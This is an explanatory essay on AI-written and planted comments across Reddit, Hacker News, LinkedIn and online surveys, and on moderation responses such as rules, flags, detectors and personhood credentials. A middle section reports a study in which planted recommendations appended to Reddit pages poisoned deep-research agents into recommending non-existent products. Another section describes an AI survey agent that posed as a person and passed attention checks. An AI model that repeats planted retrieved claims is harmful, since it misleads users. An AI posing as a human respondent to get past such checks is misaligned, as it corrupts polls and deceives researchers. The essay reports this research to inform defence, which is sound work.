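Votes don't reliably push AI-written comments down either. La Cava and colleagues compared the scores of AI-written Reddit comments with those of 1,000 random sets of human comments from the same subreddit and month. The AI-written comments scored about as well, and in a few cases better. The data cover only long comments and end in 2024. In the r/changemyview experiment, AI comments persuaded people more often than human ones.

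The largest study of how people respond to AI-assisted writing is of posts on LinkedIn, where people write under their own names to colleagues and possible employers. Wu and colleagues analysed 995,629 posts, comparing posts by the same author. A post that scored 0.1 higher on the AI-text detector EditLens received about 1.5% more reactions, which is about one extra reaction for the median post, with 66.

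AI-assisted LinkedIn posts were longer, contained fewer links and more often asked readers to comment, share or follow. Together with a few other features, these differences account for 92% of the association between AI use and engagement, so the writing itself explains little of it. Length alone accounts for 60%. Authors whose AI use rose by at least 0.1 posted 10.7% more often afterwards, compared with 4.5% for those whose use fell by at least 0.1. AI may therefore affect what LinkedIn users see mostly by leading people to write more.

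The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to Reddit or Hacker News, because LinkedIn isn't a forum and reactions there are often a courtesy between colleagues. Reddit and Hacker News also don't reward requests to "follow for more". The study still shows why engagement is a poor measure of approval, since longer posts got more engagement whether or not readers agreed with them.

People also use stars on GitHub, where developers share code, as a sign that an AI project is popular, but stars can be bought. Hao He and colleagues, in *4.5 Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024), searched the site's records for accounts that did almost nothing but star projects and for groups that starred the same projects at about the same time. Most of the suspicious stars promoted short-lived projects containing malware, often disguised as pirated software or game cheats. Some ordinary projects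 seem to have bought stars too, but the boost lasted less than two months. A sudden jump in stars after a Hacker News post may come from genuine interest, so a jump alone doesn't show that somebody paid.

### Planted comments in chatbots' answers

Many people now ask a chatbot what others think of a product instead of reading the threads, which can give a single fake comment more influence. One fake among 100 comments shifts a 60% positive share by less than a percentage point, but a chatbot may base its recommendation on that one comment.

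Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested three openly available research agents, which run many web searches and write a report from the results. They first asked the agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software and dating apps. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved contained material written by users, more than half of it on Reddit. The same few pages kept appearing for differently worded questions, so somebody who wants to influence the answers can find out in advance where to comment.

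The researchers then invented a product or business for each topic and wrote a recommendation of about 13 words. When an agent's search returned the page they had chosen, their software added the recommendation to the end of the text before the agent saw it. They never posted the recommendation online. With an agent called Co-STORM, the altered page came up in 61% of runs, and the report mentioned the invented product in 31% of all runs, about half of those in which the page came up. Asked about Mexican restaurants near Austin, the agent called a restaurant that doesn't exist "highly recommended" and cited the Reddit thread.

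How often this worked depended on the subject. Once an agent had retrieved the altered page, it mentioned a fake roadside assistance service in 67% to 100% of its reports, but a fake cryptocurrency in at most 30%. In a later test with 460 questions about medical supplements, a single altered page led to a recommendation of a non-existent compound 10% of the time.

Some features of the experiment made the attack easier than it would be in practice. The agents usually saw only a snippet of about 25 words from each page, and the planted sentence made up about a third of it. But even when the agents received whole threads, where the planted text was at most 4% of the words, the mention rate after retrieval was still 30% to 53%. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a newer model might be less easily misled. But the planted text was in the least prominent position, and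 a real campaign could use fake votes to move its comment up.

The researchers couldn't test whether ChatGPT makes the same mistake, because altering what commercial systems retrieve would have meant posting fake comments on the real web, which they considered unethical. Instead, they looked at which sources those systems cited. Pages written by users made up 12.1% of the citations in reports by Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only three of the 748 in reports by OpenAI's Deep Research. Gemini therefore looks much more exposed to planted comments, though a system can use a page without citing it.

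404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* adds a case that the moderators of r/biohackers believe was real manipulation. Somebody asked for advice about cholesterol and included screenshots from a dose-tracking app. After people replied, the poster added a link to the app "since people keep asking". The moderators thought the app's creators were responsible and deleted the thread, but the article gives no admission or payment record. A Reddit spokesperson told 404 Media that attempts to influence chatbots can backfire when users can tell that a comment isn't authentic. But users would have little chance of spotting a planted comment like "choose Sol Azteca for authentic cuisine", because a real diner could have written it.

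### AI respondents in surveys

Polls that anyone can sign up to answer have a similar weakness. In a paper published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2025, Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested an AI agent that fills in online surveys. The agent adopted a persona with an age, education and income, remembered its earlier answers and matched its writing to the persona's education. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which catch careless respondents and simple bots. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 such respondents would have been enough to change the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 American presidential election.

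Those races were close, so a few responses could decide which candidate was ahead, just as a 4% share of fakes can reverse a thread that is 52% positive. The polls on AI are much more lopsided. Ignoring the adjustments pollsters make to their samples, about 1,800 of the 3,488 people in Pew's survey were more concerned than excited, and about 300 were more excited than concerned. About 1,500 of the concerned people would have to be fake for the two groups to be equal.

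Westwood showed what an agent can do but did not show how many are answering surveys. The suspected AI answers in *A Penny for Your Prompts* suggest that people do use AI to answer some questions in surveys that recruit them online for pay. But a person who pastes in a chatbot's answer to an essay question may still give their own opinions in the rest of the survey.

The main defence is to control who can enter. Of the five surveys Roser compared, four used panels recruited at random, mostly by post to randomly selected home addresses, and the fifth was done by dialling random telephone numbers. Someone with a thousand AI agents can't volunteer them for such a panel, although an invited member could still let an agent answer. Roser left out opt-in polls because they were already unreliable before agents could take them. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth,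 compared with 3% when Pew asked its random panel the same question.

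## What forums can do about AI-written and planted comments

Pollsters can keep AI agents out of a survey by choosing whom to invite, but a forum that lets anyone join has to deal with AI-written and planted comments after they appear. Some of its options, such as a written rule or a flag button, cost almost nothing. The most expensive is requiring proof that a person is behind each account.

### The Hacker News rule

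In about August 2025, dang wrote that Hacker News had never allowed generated comments, a position he had stated publicly since at least 2020. The site's guidelines didn't mention the ban, and he was reluctant to add it because he thought it arguably followed from the existing rules, the technology was changing quickly, and the community was handling the problem well.

The question came up again in December 2025, when embedding-shape complained on Hacker News about people pasting chatbots' answers into threads. The post, *Should "I asked $AI, and it said" replies be forbidden*, got 962 points. tptacek replied that such comments already broke the rules, because Hacker News works like a common law system, with the guidelines as a constitution and the moderators' comments as precedents. If the moderators wrote everything down, tptacek argued, fewer people would read the guidelines and more would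 quibble over their wording. embedding-shape objected that newcomers would learn of this rule only by breaking it or seeing someone else break it.

In March 2026, Hacker News added this rule to its guidelines: "Don't post generated comments or AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans." The thread usefulposter posted about it, *Don't post generated/AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans*, had 4,102 points and 1,582 comments about a day later.

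By then the community was coping less well. In February marginalia.nu had published the figures on em dashes in new accounts' comments. Key Discussions' *Hacker News moves toward restricting Show HN posts* (2026) noted that a request to stop new accounts from posting had drawn more than 600 votes. Around June, dang defended imperfect enforcement, saying that generated text was inundating the site and that the community felt strongly about it.

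The rule doesn't cover software projects, which users present in posts labelled "Show HN". Many of these projects are now AI-generated, and dang said they were overwhelming the system with noise. He didn't want to exclude them. His reasons were that some are good, more people can now make things, fighting the future is foolish, and there is no obvious way to keep them out. The rule doesn't cover linked articles either. When asked in July why the site treats articles differently from comments, dang said he didn't have a good answer yet.

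Few large platforms go as far as Hacker News does with comments. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, collected the policies of 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025. Just over two-thirds explicitly addressed AI-generated content. Most of the policies focused on labelling it and removing it when it broke general rules, such as those against harmful content.

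### Objections to the rule

*Opposing the Ban on AI-Generated/Edited Comments on HN* argues that readers should judge a comment by its content, since a good argument is no worse for coming from a machine. In the July thread on dang's enforcement, a user called grayclhn argued that the source matters because, when an AI-written document contains a mistake, a reader can't tell whether the person misunderstood the subject or failed to proofread. Grayclhn added that if the document contains a surprising idea, there may be nobody who can explain it.

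How much the source matters depends on the kind of comment. A reader can check a proof or a piece of code without knowing who wrote it, but "I used this coding agent for six months and it saved me a day a week" is evidence only if it happened. A generated comment like this is worthless, though an AI-edited one may still report a real experience. The objection is therefore much stronger against the ban on AI editing than against the ban on generated comments.

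The ban on editing also affects people who write in a second language. The opponents' page argues that AI can help good engineers with poor English get a fair hearing, and that the rule favours native speakers. Another user, edanm, asked whether requesting a synonym from a chatbot would count as editing. According to dang, the moderators included editing in the ban to protect these writers, because he had seen many of them abused for using ChatGPT to fix their grammar. He acknowledged that the rule needs care, and said the moderators deliberately avoid making rules precise.

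In the replies, a user called BeetleB pointed out a gap in that defence. Readers notice AI editing only when it leaves traces, so moderators see only the cases that went badly. Suppose 100 people use AI to correct their English and readers notice ten of them. If everyone obeys the rule, it spares those ten some abuse but takes a useful tool away from the other 90. BeetleB wanted something like a rule against abusing people for their prose, which would protect the ten and let the 90 keep the tool. But moderators would have to enforce it in every thread, and readers who dislike AI prose could still silently downvote it.

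The critics also say the rule is unenforceable. No forum can reliably detect a lightly corrected comment, but a rule can influence people who want to follow it. According to dang, the guidelines exist mostly to give moderators something to point to when they explain how to use the site. The rule should therefore work best on well-meaning users who didn't know that pasting in a chatbot's answer was unwelcome, and worst on anyone planting comments.

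### Flags, account limits and topic restrictions

The easiest form of enforcement is to let readers flag comments. In early 2025 dang said that users could downvote or flag comments they thought were generated, but that calling them out publicly was "more of a grey area" because it is easy to get wrong. Flags catch text that several readers find obviously machine-made, but miss generated text that readers can't recognise and paid comments that sound sincere.

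Readers also use flags against opinions they dislike. In July 2026 the user mh- complained that thoughtful comments were increasingly being hidden because they went against the rest of the thread. dang suspected that the site's software had classed many of them as AI-written, but the example mh- supplied turned out to have nothing to do with AI. Hacker News may soon ask people why they flagged a post, with suspected AI writing as one of the options. That would help moderators distinguish flags for AI writing from flags for disagreement, although people can give a false reason.

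Limits on new accounts stop promoters who register, post an advertisement and leave. Hacker News restricts Show HN posts this way. According to *Can anyone point me to a ShowHN first post policy documentation?*, newcomers see a message telling them to get to know the community and contribute first. A company can get around such limits by buying aged Reddit accounts. The limits also affect many honest people. If AI wrote 16% of new accounts' comments, the rough minimum from marginalia.nu's figures, blocking all new accounts would remove about five human comments for every AI-written one.

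A gentler version is to delay new posts instead of blocking them. In the discussion of Show HN, the user maxbond suggested letting each person submit one project a week and holding it in a queue until several established members approved it. Rejected authors would get comments and could try again. Reviewers would need old accounts, to make it harder for people to approve their own projects from sockpuppets. They wouldn't need much karma because, in maxbond's view, some of the most knowledgeable members rarely post.

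Rate limits restrict how much one account can post. In 2023 a Hacker News user complained about being told to slow down after five comments in a day, the last of them more than two hours earlier (RjQoLCOSwiIKfpm, in *Why are 5 comments/day “posting too fast”, what precisely is “too fast”?*). The user had searched for a definition of the limit and found none. Keeping the limit secret makes it harder for spammers to stay just below it, but honest users don't know how much they can post either. With a limit of five comments a day, an operator who wants to post 100 in a day needs 20 accounts. A campaign in which each account praises a product once wouldn't reach the limit.

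A forum can also restrict a topic that attracts promotion. The moderators of r/biohackers banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy and moved those discussions into weekly threads, according to Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* (2026). They believed that companies were starting discussions with vague but engaging questions and then working in brand names. The restriction stops companies from starting threads this way and gives moderators fewer threads to watch. However, sellers can still comment in the weekly thread, and people with honest questions can no longer start their own. A general programming forum could do the same with "Which coding agent should I use?", but on r/ClaudeCode a ban on discussing coding agents would remove most of the discussion.

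### Using a detector to choose what people review

AI-text detectors take more work than user flags, mainly because somebody has to deal with the results. Suppose a forum receives 10,000 comments a day, 3% of them AI-written, and its detector catches 80% of AI-written comments but also flags 1% of human ones. The detector flags 240 of the 300 AI-written comments and misses the other 60. It also flags 97 of the 9,700 human comments, so 71% of the 337 flagged comments are AI-written.

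A forum that removed every flagged comment would wrongly remove about 35,000 human comments a year. Moderators could instead choose a stricter cut-off or have a person review each flag. The table compares these options, assuming that the stricter cut-off catches 50% of AI-written comments and wrongly flags 0.1% of human ones. It also assumes that a careful reviewer confirms 90% of the correct flags and 20% of the wrong ones, while a trusting reviewer confirms 90% of both.

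| Policy | AI-written comments removed per day | Human comments removed per day | Share of removals that are correct | AI-written comments left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove everything flagged | 240 | 97 | 71% | 60 |
| Use a stricter cut-off | 150 | 10 | 94% | 150 |
| Careful reviewer | 216 | 19 | 92% | 84 |
| Trusting reviewer | 216 | 87 | 71% | 84 |

Human review improves accuracy only if the reviewer can tell correct flags from wrong ones. A reviewer who trusts the detector reads 337 comments a day, which takes more than 11 hours at two minutes each, and the removals are no more accurate than the detector's flags. A reviewer who only rereads the comment will probably do little better, since most people are bad at recognising AI text and knowing that the detector flagged it may sway them. The reviewer needs evidence the detector didn't use, such as the account's other comments or its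 answer to a question.

A forum can mix some unflagged comments into the review queue without telling reviewers which they are. If reviewers call these AI-written as often as the flagged ones, their judgement is adding nothing. These comments also give the forum a rough idea of what the detector misses.

### What should follow a flag

When 29% of flags are wrong, a forum's first response to a flag should be easy to reverse. Hacker News hides comments that its software classes as AI-written, but users can vouch for them or email the moderators. The user defrost wrote in the July thread that the moderators had restored comments after such emails. Defrost also vouched for a different comment, and dang replied that it was AI-written. Vouching is therefore better evidence that readers value a comment than that a person wrote it.

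Forums should also tell commenters why a comment was hidden. People who don't realise that their grammar checker leaves signs of AI can stop using it once told. An explanation helps people trying to evade the detector a little, but they can already test it by posting variations and checking which ones disappear. A public "AI-written" label would be a worse first step than hiding the comment, because in the example it would falsely accuse 97 people a day in front of the people they were talking to.

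Repeated flags justify stronger action. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human comments at random, the chance that it flags at least three of one person's ten comments is about 1 in 8,800. If all ten comments are AI-written and the detector has an 80% true positive rate, three or more flags are almost certain. But a detector that mistakes one person's careful second-language English for AI writing will probably do so again, so that person will collect flags much faster than if errors were random. Before banning a long-standing user, moderators should run the detector on comments the person posted before ChatGPT. Newcomers have no such comments, so moderators may have to ask them how they wrote the flagged ones.

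Measures against AI-written text don't apply to planted comments that a person typed. For those, forums can check whether the commenter has an undisclosed interest. An employee who discloses the connection can often leave the comment up, since readers can then allow for the bias. If several accounts appear to be working together, the forum's staff can compare their votes and access logs. Reddit's volunteer moderators can't see those records, so they have to refer such cases to the company.

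### Reddit's labels and human checks

Reddit took a different approach from Hacker News. In March 2026 its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that "bots must wear name tags", as quoted in MediaPost's *AI Threatens Ad Quality, Rewrites The Internet*. Accounts that use automation in permitted ways carry an "[App]" label. According to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026), Reddit already labelled content from apps built on its own developer platform, and from 31 March it extended the label to account profiles. Developers of other permitted bots can register for the label.

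Labels don't help readers spot disguised bots, because the operators of those bots won't register them. But labelling gives Reddit a simple rule to enforce, since an unlabelled bot breaks the rules even if its comments are harmless. It also lets useful bots stay, and these make up most of the 3,389 that Sun and colleagues catalogued.

Reddit also asks some accounts to prove that a person is using them. Huffman said these checks would be rare and would go to accounts that seemed "fishy", according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. TechSpot reported that signs of automation, such as unusually rapid posting, can trigger a check, and that accounts that fail may face restrictions.

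One way to check that an account belongs to a person is a passkey, a cryptographic key that a phone or computer uses only after its owner approves, for example by touching a sensor or looking at a camera. Reddit's co-founder Alexis Ohanian doubted that the company could persuade its users to accept face-scanning. 9to5Mac replied that Apple's Face ID never shares the scan with the app. Other methods may include government identity documents, which some countries and American states require under age-verification laws, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026). Huffman wrote that the aim was to confirm that a person is behind the account, "not who that person is". Some users weren't reassured, including nixCraft, who posted "I am not giving you any ID" on Mastodon.

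A passkey shows that somebody approved a request at one moment. It doesn't prevent one person from approving requests for 50 accounts, or from letting a program post afterwards. It also isn't meant to show who wrote a comment. Reddit CEO Huffman wants to know whether a human is using the site "regardless of the tooling you're using" (Biometric Update's *Reddit CEO weighs biometrics, passkeys for proof of personhood*). Slashdot reported that writing posts with AI doesn't break Reddit's sitewide policies, though moderators can forbid it in their own subreddits.

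There is little evidence on how well these measures work. Reddit removes about 100,000 bot accounts a day, according to MediaPost, but that number could be high because detection works well or because new bots are easy to create. In July Hutchinson reported more than 23 million spam views a day. Views are a more relevant measure because a planted comment that nobody reads does little harm, but a single figure can't show whether the March measures helped. The share of challenged accounts that failed, and how many of those belonged to people, would be more informative.

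Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Reddit still asked users to prove they were human only when it suspected a bot. From a seller's advertised price of $0.02 per upvote, the article calculated that 20 votes, costing 40 cents, would lift a planted post into the vote range of posts that chatbots quote, but nobody tested whether this would work. Reddit has a financial interest in catching bots because human conversation is its selling point to advertisers and to buyers of access to its archive. But checking everyone would drive away some of the people advertisers pay to reach.

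Reddit also lets users hide posts and comments from their public profiles. This protects people from harassers who search their histories, but it makes outside checks harder because readers can't see when an account praises the same product everywhere. Moderators can still see the history for a limited time after a user takes part in their subreddit.

### Personhood credentials

A forum can't use passkeys to determine whether two accounts belong to the same person. A personhood credential is meant to make this possible without revealing who the person is. In *Personhood Credentials* (2024), Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed that an issuer should give each person at most one credential, and that nobody, including the issuer, should be able to connect the person's activity on different sites.

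In a typical design, the issuer first checks that somebody is a real person who hasn't already enrolled, perhaps from a government document or an iris scan. The person's phone creates a secret number, s, and the issuer signs a disguised version of it without seeing the number itself. When the person joins a forum, the phone calculates a code:

c = H(s, forum name)

H is a hash function, which always gives the same output for the same input but can't practically be reversed. The phone sends c with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that c comes from a properly signed secret without revealing the secret. If the same person tries to open a second account, the forum receives the same c and can refuse. Another forum's name produces a different c, so the two forums can't match their users by comparing codes.

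A limit of one account per person would make sockpuppets much harder to run. The University of Zurich team ran more than 30 accounts on r/changemyview, and under this limit it would have needed more than 30 willing people. The network that defended Nvidia would have needed over 400.

Anonymous credentials could also help people who use private windows or VPNs to protect their privacy, by letting them into sites without identifying themselves. Belshaw's *Anonymous credentials for the web (no, not those kind)* quotes a Mozilla post about how sites treat these visitors as likely bots and meet them with registration walls and endless CAPTCHAs.

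Privacy is still at risk because somebody has to check identities at the start. An issuer that keeps iris scans or documents may leak them, and a government might order it to hand them over. The limit on accounts causes problems even if the cryptography works perfectly. If each person could have only one account, an employee who wanted to criticise an AI company couldn't open a throwaway account, and would have to post under their usual pseudonym or stay silent. Allowing two or three accounts per person would help, but would also give each person planting comments two or three. The limit would also stop anyone a forum had wrongly banned from starting again.

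Credentials also exclude people who have no suitable phone or documents, live far from an issuer, or don't trust any of the issuers. Suppose a forum has 1,000 accounts, of which 30 are bots, and 3% of its human users can't or won't verify. If the forum required a credential from everyone, it would shut out all 30 bots and about 29 people. If it asked only 100 suspicious accounts, of which 25 were bots, it would shut out those 25 and about two people, but the other five bots would remain. This is a good argument for checking only suspicious accounts, as Reddit does, provided the suspicions are reasonably accurate.

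Even if everybody had a credential, a verified person could paste in a chatbot's answer, let a program post from their account, or accept money to recommend a product. Limiting each person to one account would force a company to recruit more people to plant comments, which might raise its costs considerably. It wouldn't stop influencers from posting under their own names without disclosing that they were paid.
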